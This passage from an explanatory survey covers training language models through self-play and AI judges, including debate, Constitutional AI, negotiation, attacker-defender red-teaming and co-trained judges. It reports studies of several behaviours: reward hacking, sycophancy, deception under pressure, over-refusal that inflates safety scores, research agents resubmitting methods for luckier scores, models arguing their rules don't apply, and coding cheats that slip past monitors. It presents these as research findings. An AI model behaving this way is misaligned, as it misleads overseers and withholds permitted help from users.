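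These samples are small, as Kim stresses. The competitive model won 49% of the 57 comparisons with a winner, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 62%, so it could be meaningfully better or worse than the other model. The survival reward was also flawed. It depended on whether the opponent cited the same authorities as the model answer, but a good opposing lawyer cites the law for the other side. The attack therefore had almost no effect on the reward, and both models were trained on nearly the same reward.

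Even if the survival reward had worked, an opponent might have helped less here than in mathematics. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic helped mainly by stopping the proposer from persuading the judge to accept wrong solutions. Much of Kim's reward, however, came from automatic checks on citations, required legal elements and format, which persuasive writing can't influence.

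## Can a model learn aligned behaviour by playing several roles and reflecting?

The critics in the debate experiments looked for mistakes in an answer, but a critic can also check an answer against a rule, such as a rule against helping people break into computers. The model can then rewrite the answer in response. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic built a training method on this idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022). One model writes an answer, criticises it using a list of plain-English principles called the "constitution", and revises it.

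Suppose a user asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi network. The model writes a first answer, which may well be a list of tools. The program selects a principle, perhaps one about illegal acts, and prompts the model to explain how its answer conflicts with that principle. It then prompts the model to rewrite the answer to fix the problem. After one or more rounds of criticism and revision, the program trains the model to imitate the final revision when given only the original request, so that the model learns to give such an answer without being criticised first.

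This first stage has no reward, and nobody decides whether a revision is good enough. The judge comes in at the second stage, where the model writes two answers to each request and a model picks the one that fits a principle better. These picks train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds much as in RLHF. People still wrote the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness, but they no longer had to label which answers were harmful. (Later "self-rewarding" models go further and score their own answers as they train.)

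The method relies on the model being better at recognising a bad answer than at avoiding one. That seems plausible for the wifi request, but less so when two reasonable principles conflict, because the critic can then find fault with any answer.

### Negotiating with a copy of itself

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) train a model on conflicts of this kind. One dilemma is whether a hospital's last ventilator should go to a young parent or to an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. In a milder one, a coworker keeps taking credit for shared ideas. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality.

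For each dilemma, the program gives one persona to the model in training, Qwen3-14B, and the opposing persona to a frozen copy of it. The two take turns proposing solutions for up to seven rounds. After each round an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether they have settled on a single concrete plan. If they have, the model in training writes the plan up, and GPT-4o mini gives the write-up a score $s$ from 0 to 5. The reward is

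$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the two sides agree within seven rounds} \\ 0 & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective with four parts: knowledge, benevolence, power (the capacity to carry out one's intentions) and vitality (the capacity to adapt and keep growing). The update changes the probability of the words in the negotiation but not those in the write-up, because Anantaprayoon and colleagues consider summarising the easier skill.

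A reward of zero for failure puts a lot of pressure on the model to agree. Suppose that seven of eight negotiations over one dilemma end in plans that score 4, and the eighth runs out of time. The mean reward is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so each success has an advantage of 0.38 and the failure −2.65. The prompt tells the negotiators to stay true to their personas, but the reward doesn't depend on how well the plan serves either persona, so a negotiator that gives in early can earn as much as one that finds a real compromise.

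During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The worst score in each group of negotiations rose from about 1.6 to 3.9. The best score had reached nearly 5 by the middle of training, so the model mainly learned to avoid low-scoring negotiations.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested the model on 100 new dilemmas with new personas. A different judge, GPT-5.2, compared write-ups from two models in both orders. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order. One comparison model had trained for the same objective by answering open-ended questions alone, without negotiation. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named model won.

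| Comparison | Collective Agency | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone vs original | 58.0% | 41.8% |
| Trained by negotiation vs original | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiation vs trained alone | 51.4% | 72.8% |

Training the model alone for the objective made it worse at resolving conflicts, while training it by negotiation made it better. But the model trained alone had not practised on dilemmas either, so the improvement may not have come from negotiating. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the dialogue, the dilemmas and the personas. When the models always chose the most probable next word, the negotiation-trained model's win rate against the original model fell to 57.1%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs. On ordinary open-ended questions, it lost to the model trained alone, winning about 40%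 of comparisons.

Quick agreement was a poor sign of quality. The model trained alone reached agreement in 1.67 rounds on average, almost as quickly as the best model, which was trained by negotiation and needed 1.64. The original model needed 2.07, but the judge rated its resolutions above those of the model trained alone. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that fast agreement may mean premature compromise. They did not have people rate the results.

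It's unclear whether the judge can tell a good resolution from an evasive one. In one dilemma, a client confesses to a therapist that he committed a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. The model trained by negotiation recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession, and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client can refuse, which is when the dilemma becomes hard. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's in part because the original overpromised exoneration and left too much to the client, though both complaints also apply to the answer it preferred.

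### When the reward is agreement with oneself

KnowRL, a 2025 method, aims to teach a model what it knows and what it doesn't, without a second persona or an outside judge. The model generates tasks, judges several times whether it could do each one, and gets a reward when its judgements agree.

Suppose the model says "I can do this" with probability $p$ each time. In a simplified version of the reward, two independent judgements agree with probability

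$$A(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{dA}{dp} = 4p - 2$$

The slope is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so training pushes each judgement further towards the answer the model already favours. A model that says yes 70% of the time agrees with itself 58% of the time. If training raises the 70% to 100%, agreement also rises to 100%, whether or not the model can do the task.

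This can still make the model more accurate. Suppose that the model gives the right judgement 70% of the time on 80 out of 100 tasks, and the wrong one 70% of the time on the other 20. A single judgement is then right 62% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its more common judgement on each task, accuracy rises to 80% without any outside information. But the developer could have reached the same 80% without training, by asking several times and taking the majority judgement. Training also makes the 20 mistakes harder to find. Asking again might have revealed the model's uncertainty before training, when it was right on those tasks 30% of the time, but now it is wrong every time.

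The model can also earn the reward more easily by saying yes to everything. A developer can rule this out only with tasks whose feasibility someone has independently established, for instance by having the model attempt them and checking the results.

Training on reflective dialogues has a related problem, although it involves no reward. The model trains on short conversations in the hope that it will learn to reflect habitually. In these conversations, one speaker rephrases a question, adds a new fact or asserts something false, and the other keeps its answer, revises it or admits doubt. It is hard to know which of these three responses is right, and examples selected for consistency can teach a model to defend its mistakes.

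A method from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is an example of this risk. In the study, AI agents invented ways to train particular faults out of other models, and one agent's method targeted sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief. The model answers a question and then receives a templated objection ("Are you sure? I think it is ..."). Under two different instructions, the same model writes one reply that stands by its answer and one that gives in. DPO, which trains on preference pairs, then makes the reply that stands by the answer more probable and the other less probable. The agent's summary describes the preferred answer as consistent with the evidence, but the recipe as printed has no step that checks whether the original answer was right.

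One of the human researchers who also contributed ideas to the study proposed a safeguard for the case of deception, where a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. The program would ask the model each question from a public science quiz in two or three phrasings, about five times over, and keep the question only if nearly all the answers agreed with each other and with the quiz's own answer. The model would then learn to stand by answers that are both stable and correct. The method requires questions with known answers.

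### Attack and defence

The roles can also compete. *Chasing Moving Targets* describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model alternates between attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to get harmful help, and the defender has to respond safely. A separate model decides which role won. The attacker keeps looking for new weaknesses as the defender improves, so developers don't depend on a fixed set of attacks.

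The defender may forget how to handle an attack that the attacker has stopped using. Safety Self-Play, another method with one model in both roles, therefore stores past attacks and replays them, with a preference for those the defender handled badly. It chooses them with an upper-confidence-bound rule. The standard rule of this kind gives attack $i$ the priority

$$\bar f_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

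where $\bar f_i$ is how often the defender has failed against it, $n_i$ the number of times the program has replayed it, $N$ the total number of replays and $c$ a constant. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the defender writes ten answers in each replay. It failed in 60% of its answers over ten replays of one attack, and in 30% of its answers in a single replay of another. The priorities are about 0.84 and 1.07, so the program tries the second attack next, because one replay says little about how dangerous it is.

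AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, so practice at attacking doesn't change the weights of the model that people will use. Its game also doesn't have to be zero-sum.

In all of these games, a defender that refuses everything never loses if every prompt is harmful. Developers therefore mix in harmless prompts and reward the defender for answering them. How many they need depends on how good the defender is. A defender that tries to tell the two kinds apart and gets 15% wrong earns 0.85 on average. If 10% of the prompts are harmless, refusing everything earns 0.90, which is still better. If half are harmless, refusing everything earns only 0.50. Some of the harmless prompts should also look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Otherwise, the defender can do well just by spotting alarming words.

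Chen and colleagues measured how much over-refusal can raise safety scores. In one experiment, their agents tried to make a small model, Phi-4-mini, refuse harmful requests, and the evaluation disqualified any method that made it refuse too many harmless ones. On the HarmBench test, the disqualified methods closed 80.1% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods. On another test, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The most extreme model helped with only 6% of harmless requests.

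The pattern was similar when other agents tried for a week to reduce ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Of the 340 trained versions that received scores, 73 failed a check, 69 of them at least partly because they refused too often. The best version that passed scored 21.6 out of 100 for safety, and the best that failed scored 48.0. Without the check, the agents would have chosen the failing version, which did better on nine of the ten faults but had become measurably less willing to answer harmless requests.

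### Learning from one's own calmer answers

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues let AI agents choose their own training methods, so the results are a useful survey of what works with little compute. Five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Each agent wrote down its method before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The agents could not use the test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

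None of the methods the paper describes in detail has a model advise and then judge. Of the 1,601 methods, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference pairs. Only two relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the half-hour limit, so its rarity is weak evidence against it. In 74% of methods, the agents used the model's own writing as part of the training data, and in 56% they kept a generated example only if it passed a rule or if repeated samples agreed.

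The best method for deception shows how a model can serve as its own teacher. It starts from the observation that Gemma-2-2B names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but may say something else if the user offers a $200 tip to hear what they want, or plants a false statement in a text to be continued. The agent's recipe had these steps:

1. Ask the model general questions from a public collection, without any pressure, and save its answers.
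2. Add pressure to the questions and train the model to give the answers it gave without it.
3. Plant a false statement in a text, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney", and train the model to correct it in three to five words before giving its own answer. Plant the true statement in the same text, and train the model to continue without a correction.
4. Add harmless instructions about format, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything a user adds to a question. Keep only answers that a program has checked for the right format.
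5. Add some of the model's ordinary answers to other requests, to preserve its general skills.

The 2,000 to 2,600 examples form a set $D$ of prompts $x$ and target answers $a$, and training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,a)\in D}\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t}, x)$$

Training raises the probability of each word of the target answer given the words before it. The agent made one pass through the data and changed only a small adapter attached to the model's attention layers, on the theory that the model's factual knowledge is stored elsewhere.

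The third step prevents the model from succeeding by contradicting every statement. It uses pairs of texts that differ only in whether the planted statement is true, so the model has nothing else to go by. The answer key for these statements is a short table of capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and similar facts. In the rest of the data, the target is the model's own belief, whether or not it is correct.

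This method closed 82% of the distance to a perfect score on the deception tests. The gain carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to a version of the model 4.5 times as large. The improvement was much smaller in a behavioural audit, where another model invents new situations and scores the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The average dishonesty score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did about as well, with 5.4. For prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in a document, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1.

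Success varied just as widely across the other faults, from 26% of the distance for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. To find out why sycophancy was so resistant, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could do. With only supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the distance with free choice of data and 6.0% with public data used as it was. Allowing one more ingredient, self-distillation, raised this to 18.7%. Here a frozen copy of the model sees the question without the user's pressure, and training minimises

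$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pressured}}, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}}, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y$ is an answer that the model in training has written under pressure and $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one good answer. Self-distillation corrects every word of the answer it actually gave, by comparing its probabilities with the copy's. The unrestricted agents went one step further and altered the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic before learning from it, which brought the total to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order is more trustworthy than the sizes.

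A copy of the model that isn't under pressure can help train the model to withstand pressure, but it can't supply knowledge that neither has. This may be partly why the method suits faults such as deception, where the model already behaves better in easier circumstances.

The results also depended on how many tests the agents had to satisfy. When Chen and colleagues let three teams work on jailbreaks with one test each, every team improved its score on its own test, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on three other tests. After training, all ten winning models also scored lower on one test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The evaluation rejected methods that clearly damaged general skills, but its samples were too small to detect drops of that size.

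Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research also proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to test and improve it, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score, but none of these became a winning method.

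In an early larger-scale test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, as measured by an audit of the ten faults. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. The comparison favours the agent because it had been optimising against this same audit. The audit also did not cover faults outside the ten.

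### Whether the behaviour lasts

Models usually go through more training after they have learned to behave well, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this for a model that had learned a constitution. They started with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and wrote five rules for it: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two are useful because the original model didn't have these preferences, so any trace of them must come from the training.

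The training had three stages. The model first read synthetic documents about the rules. It then learned to imitate answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with access to the constitution, which the model was not shown. In the last stage, it answered questions while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution and supplied the reward. This stage was therefore ordinary advisor-judge training with a frozen judge. Afterwards, the model nearly always chose the listed cheeses and the American company, and it gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. However, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in a simulated workplace.

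Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for breaking its rules. In one experiment, it earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and lost reward for answering the same requests in plain form. Over 60 training steps, the share of new disguised requests that the original gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still rose to 65%. The delay was about as long for a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so it didn't come from that rule in particular.

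The trained models had retained their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning beforehand argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Showing the trained models the constitution again did not restore their refusals. This is discouraging for methods that teach a model to reflect, because these models reflected on their rules and had learned to produce reasons to ignore them.

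In the other experiment, the models trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution learned to cheat too. Rewarding adherence to the constitution in about a quarter of the training material made no difference, perhaps because the constitution questions were single exchanges and the programming tasks took many steps. On a second set of tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of these models' cheats than of the original's.

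Some of the training did last. On short written tasks unlike the programming problems they had trained on, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. After the harmful-request experiment, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the others hardly changed. The preference for cheese mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution made little difference, although Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which it had helped.

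Earlier studies disagree about how well trained behaviour persists, and the results of these two experiments suggest why. Khursheed and colleagues mention one study in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning, and another in which a small share of conflicting examples erased what a model had learned from documents. They suggest that character training lasted in some earlier work because the later rewards didn't favour the opposite behaviour. Few developers would reward rule-breaking on purpose, but they do so by accident when a programming task has faulty tests or a judge accepts a persuasive falsehood.

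The experiments were harsher than most accidents would be, because the disguised requests made up half of each training batch and every programming task in the second experiment was open to cheating. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one model and trained it once on each constitution. A larger model that receives such rewards only occasionally might keep more of its character, or it might need only a few more training steps to lose it.

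## What happens when the judge is trained as well?

Most of the experiments so far used a fixed judge, which can become less useful as the advisor changes. Suppose the judge can spot invented sources but not subtle errors in reasoning. At first its scores separate real citations from fake ones, and the advisor stops inventing sources. Later, four answers to the same question may score 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91, regardless of which ones contain errors. GRPO still gives these answers advantages of −1 and +1, as if the differences were large, so the advisor keeps changing in ways that have little to do with quality.

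Training the judge on the advisor's newer answers could teach it finer distinctions, provided that there are labels showing which answers are better. If those labels come from the judge's own verdicts, it trains on its own mistakes, and both models can drift towards answers that only they rate highly. Methods for training a judge therefore differ mainly in where the labels come from.

### One model as writer and judge

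Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan and others, 2024) uses one model for both roles. According to Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *SERL*, the model scores each of its answers separately, then trains by DPO on pairs based on these scores. The model is first trained on supervised examples of good answers and good evaluations, which provide some outside information at the start. Nothing in the later rounds rewards accurate judging, but the judging still changes because both roles use the same weights. Chu and colleagues warn that labelling the model's highest-scoring answer as better and the lowest-scoring as worse can reinforce its biases.

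SELF-JUDGE, also from 2024, learns to judge from human preference labels. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* describes turning each human comparison into a question that the model answers with a single token, A or B. The model also learns to imitate the preferred answers, which raised its accuracy on new human comparisons from 66.5% to 68.3%. Training then continues with two copies of the model. The advisor writes pairs of answers and learns from the verdicts of the other copy, a frozen judge. The judge therefore stops learning before the advisor starts to change, and from then on it has the usual weakness of a frozen judge.

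The frozen copy also serves as the reference model that DPO needs, which saves memory. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way won 44.9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 33.5% for RLHF with a separate reward model. The finished model can also pick the best of its own answers by knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons for eight answers instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

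SERL trains the judging throughout, using prompts but no labels. For each prompt, Qwen3-8B writes four answers and compares every pair four times, with the order swapped in half the comparisons. An answer's reward is roughly the share of comparisons it wins. Wins by longer answers count for less, and comparisons between answers of very different lengths don't count at all. If $w$ is an answer's reward, each of the 24 verdicts then has a reward of its own:

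$$R_J = \operatorname{sign}\big(w_{\text{winner}} - w_{\text{loser}}\big)$$

Suppose the model prefers A to B in three comparisons out of four, and A also has the higher reward overall. The three verdicts for A earn +1 and the verdict for B earns −1, whichever answer is better. This is a consensus reward, and it has the same weakness as KnowRL's.

Training the judge nevertheless helped. A few dozen training steps raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% when Ou and colleagues left out the judge's reward. They think the trained judge probably gave more accurate feedback, but the comparison measured the answers, not the judge's accuracy. A more consistent judge also gives less noisy rewards, which could speed up learning even if its mistakes remained.

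In a further test without swapping the order of the answers, the judge came to prefer whichever answer came second, and the win rate reached only 54.0%. Rewarding consistency can't correct this preference, because a judge that always picks the second answer is perfectly consistent if the order never changes, and so earns the full reward.

Labels from people aren't always better, however. Ou and colleagues also trained the model to make its summaries overlap with human-written ones. The resulting summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's, and SERL's had a 99% win rate against them with GPT-4o as the judge. Ou and colleagues attribute the result to poor reference summaries or reward hacking.

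A model that writes and judges can also measure quality in two ways, through the verdict it gives when asked and through the reward implicit in DPO, which is higher the more training has raised an answer's probability. The two measures can rank the same pair of answers differently. Zhou and others (2025), whom Chu and colleagues cite, report that making a model's internal reward models agree improves self-rewarding training. Disagreement is a useful warning, since one of the rankings must be wrong. When the measures agree, that is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because both come from the same weights and may share a mistake.

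### Mixing in known answers

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, keep the single model but give its judging something to check against. Each training batch mixes three kinds of material:

- **Checkable problems.** The model solves mathematics and coding problems, and a program checks its answers.
- **Preference data.** The model reads a question with several existing answers, scores each one, and earns a reward for matching a known ranking.
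- **Open-ended prompts.** The model writes eight answers, reads them together in a second prompt and scores them. These scores become the rewards for the answers.

For the preference data, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the known ranking is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 5 and 6, two of the three pairs are in the right order and the reward is 1/3. Ground truth comes from the checkable problems and, less directly, from the rankings, which are made by people or other models. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended prompts, so the model has some training as a judge before its scores are used as rewards.

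A Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval before training and 44.84 after URPO training on equal amounts of the three materials. It scored 42.24 when trained with a separate reward model instead. On RewardBench, which tests judges, URPO scored 85.15 and the separate reward model scored 83.55. But URPO's two scores came from different models. The model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended prompts, and a model trained on that mixture scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval.

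A third mixture is more informative about drift. The model still reached 84.70 on RewardBench when trained on preference data and its own scores for open-ended answers, without mathematics or coding. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference data instead, it reached only 62.39, not far above its 57.22 before training. They conclude that a base model probably can't learn to judge reliably from its own rewards alone. SERL used no labels, but it started from a post-trained model, which may already have learned something about people's preferences.

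### A frozen judge that has read the source

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of a model. The challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The judge also reads the article and writes a list of criteria, such as dates and names that a good answer should mention. The solver, which is the advisor here, sees only the task and has to search for the facts. Its reward is mainly the share of criteria it meets, with a deduction for very long answers. The challenger and solver train in turn, while the judge stays frozen.

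If $\bar g$ is the solver's average share of criteria met, the difficulty part of the challenger's reward is

$$1 - 2\,\big|\bar g - \tfrac12\big|$$

A task on which the solver meets half the criteria earns 1, and one on which it meets 90% earns 0.2. This part of the reward is zero unless the judge also confirms that the task is relevant to the source and names things the solver can identify.

Three rounds of this raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks from 37.7 to 43.1. Training on about 9,000 curated prompts with the same judge gave 41.5. When Kwan and colleagues froze the challenger after the first round, the average reached only 40.5, because the tasks became too easy for the solver, which was meeting 71% of the criteria. A judge's scores can therefore stop separating better answers from worse ones on easy tasks, even if the judge could still tell them apart on harder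 tasks.

Much of the judge's value came from the criteria it wrote. Varying the size of the model that graded the answers from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points, but the average fell by 2.8 points when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria. The smaller model's criteria often left out facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could meet them. The judge also needed safeguards against gaming. Without the deduction for length, the average fell to 32.8 by the third round, and without the checks on tasks it fell to 37.4, both below the untrained model's average.

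### Training all three roles

In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues train the challenger, the solver and the judge. The judge starts as an existing reward model and learns from pairs of answers to tasks set aside for this purpose. Half of the pairs are of each of these kinds:

1. **The solver's answer over the challenger's.** Both models answer the same task. The solver has trained to answer such tasks, while the challenger has trained only to make them difficult.
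2. **A combined answer over the solver's ordinary answer.** The challenger splits the task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. For a family trip to Paris, the parts were travel from New York, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary.

The method assumes that the first-named answer in each pair is better. It trains the judge to give that answer the higher score under the Bradley-Terry model, without using an answer key.

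The assumption isn't always right. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better, showing it the answers in both orders, and dropped the ties. In the first round, Claude preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9% of the time, but the combined answer to the ordinary one only 21.1% of the time. Since training uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the labels matched Claude's preferences only about 55% of the time. Combined answers began to win most comparisons in the fourth round, once the solver could handle the parts reliably, and later won 70% to 80%. By then, Claude preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's only about 66% of the time, because the tasks had become hard for both.

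The labels also record where an answer came from rather than how good it is, so the judge could learn to recognise and reward the style of combined answers. Results on RM-Bench, an independent test, are somewhat reassuring. On its hardest pairs, where the worse answer is presented more elaborately, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% during training.

Chu and colleagues also ran the method with the judge frozen to test whether training it mattered. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three without.

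| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8 billion parameters, co-trained | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3 billion parameters, co-trained | 52.62 | 22.33 |

The run with the larger frozen judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the solver reaching the limit of what the judge can distinguish. SCOPE ran for only three rounds, too few to show whether its frozen judge would have hit such a limit. But the smaller frozen judge produced a better solver on open-ended tasks than the larger one did, which is hard to explain if a judge's ability sets the limit. The choice of judge mattered here nearly as much as whether it was trained.

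The paper's headline gain of 8.0 points on open-ended tasks is J-Zero's average lead over *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose majority-vote reward suits mathematics much better than open-ended writing. J-Zero improved on the untrained models by 11.2 points with 4 billion parameters and 10.2 with 8 billion. These were base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to do so, J-Zero gained only 0.35 points on open-ended tasks and led R-Zero by 0.27. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from base models learning to answer like an assistant.

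J-Zero kept improving through ten rounds, while R-Zero and a similar method, G-Zero, peaked after two. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its benchmark scores began to fall and kept the best version. This treats the methods equally, but it uses outside tests to determine when training ends.

### How a judge and an advisor drift together

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a version of the problem small enough to calculate drift exactly. The policy, which plays the advisor, writes sequences of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed true quality $q^*(y)$ that the judge normally can't see. Both models are small neural networks, and neither uses language. The judge starts out partly accurate and keeps learning from the policy's outputs while the policy learns from the judge's scores.

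Sarr tracked four measures:

- **True quality**, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,q^*(y)$, the average quality of what the policy writes.
- **Perceived quality**, $\sum_y \pi(y)\,J(y)$, the average score from the judge.
- **Alignment**, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.
- **Entropy**, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2 \pi(y)$, which measures variety. It is 12 bits if all outputs are equally likely and 0 if the policy always writes the same one.

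True quality rose in the first round and then hardly moved in most of the five runs. By the third round, the policy was writing almost the same output every time. The judge was learning from an increasingly narrow sample and became less accurate overall, but perceived quality kept rising.

| Judge | Final true quality | Final alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
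| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated after every tenth policy update | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Updated every tenth time, with some true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continually corrected with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Freezing the judge prevented drift but barely improved the result. Updating it more slowly worked better, probably because the policy had time to explore before the judge changed. The slowly updated judge was slightly less aligned than the frozen one but trained a much better policy. The alignment measure covers all 4,096 possible outputs, so it may poorly reflect the judge's alignment on the few that the policy is choosing between.

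These differences are smaller than they look. One bad run pulled down the basic method's average, and Sarr says that using several judges removed this outlier without raising the best result a run could reach. If so, about half of the slower judge's lead of 0.32 may come from avoiding a bad run. Sarr also tried several settings for most of the remedies and reported the best one for each. Still, the simulation suggests that J-Zero's stability may come partly from the slow pace of its judge, which changes only after the solver has trained for 15 steps, as well as from the labels.

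### Filtering the tasks

A loop can also fail because of the tasks it trains on. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write short Python programs and to predict the programs' output. They compared two rewards for the predictions. One reward depended on whether the prediction matched the program's real output. For the other, they sampled 16 predictions and rewarded each according to how many of the 16 agreed with it, without a judge model or ground truth.

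They also tested a filter that allows a program into training only if it runs and prints the same output both times it is run. To check that the results didn't depend on peculiarities of Python, they repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language where every valid program produces a single whole number. The table shows accuracy at predicting outputs, with ranges where they tried two ways of rewarding the program writer.

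| Reward for predictions | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Real output | Off | Below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | Below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct predictions. Without it, neither reward worked in Python, because the model wrote programs whose output can vary from run to run. For example, Python prints the members of a set in no fixed order. Checking against one such output teaches the model little. The agreement reward does more harm because these programs earn the highest rewards, since predictions agree on them most easily.

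Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for stability than the reward does. The Python results support this well, but the filter also relies on ground truth, since it has to run the program. The experiment therefore compares using the Python interpreter to vet tasks with using it to mark predictions. In the simple language, where outputs are never ambiguous, rewarding correct predictions was enough to prevent a collapse, though the model learned little.

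Without the filter, access to real outputs could even speed up the collapse. When the program writer's reward used real outputs but predictions were still rewarded for agreement, the model wrote cleaner programs and its predictions converged sooner on shared wrong answers. In the simple language, however, this setup ended with higher accuracy than the one without real outputs (0.38 against 0.18), so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

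The filter didn't have to fail completely to cause damage. Pu and colleagues let through a growing share of the programs it should have rejected, while rewarding agreement:

- **At 5%**, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new programs hardly changed, at 0.67.
- **At 20%**, accuracy on new programs was still 0.65.
- **At 40%**, it was 0.004. An average over a wider set of tests was still 0.33, slightly above its starting value of 0.31, and so hid the collapse.

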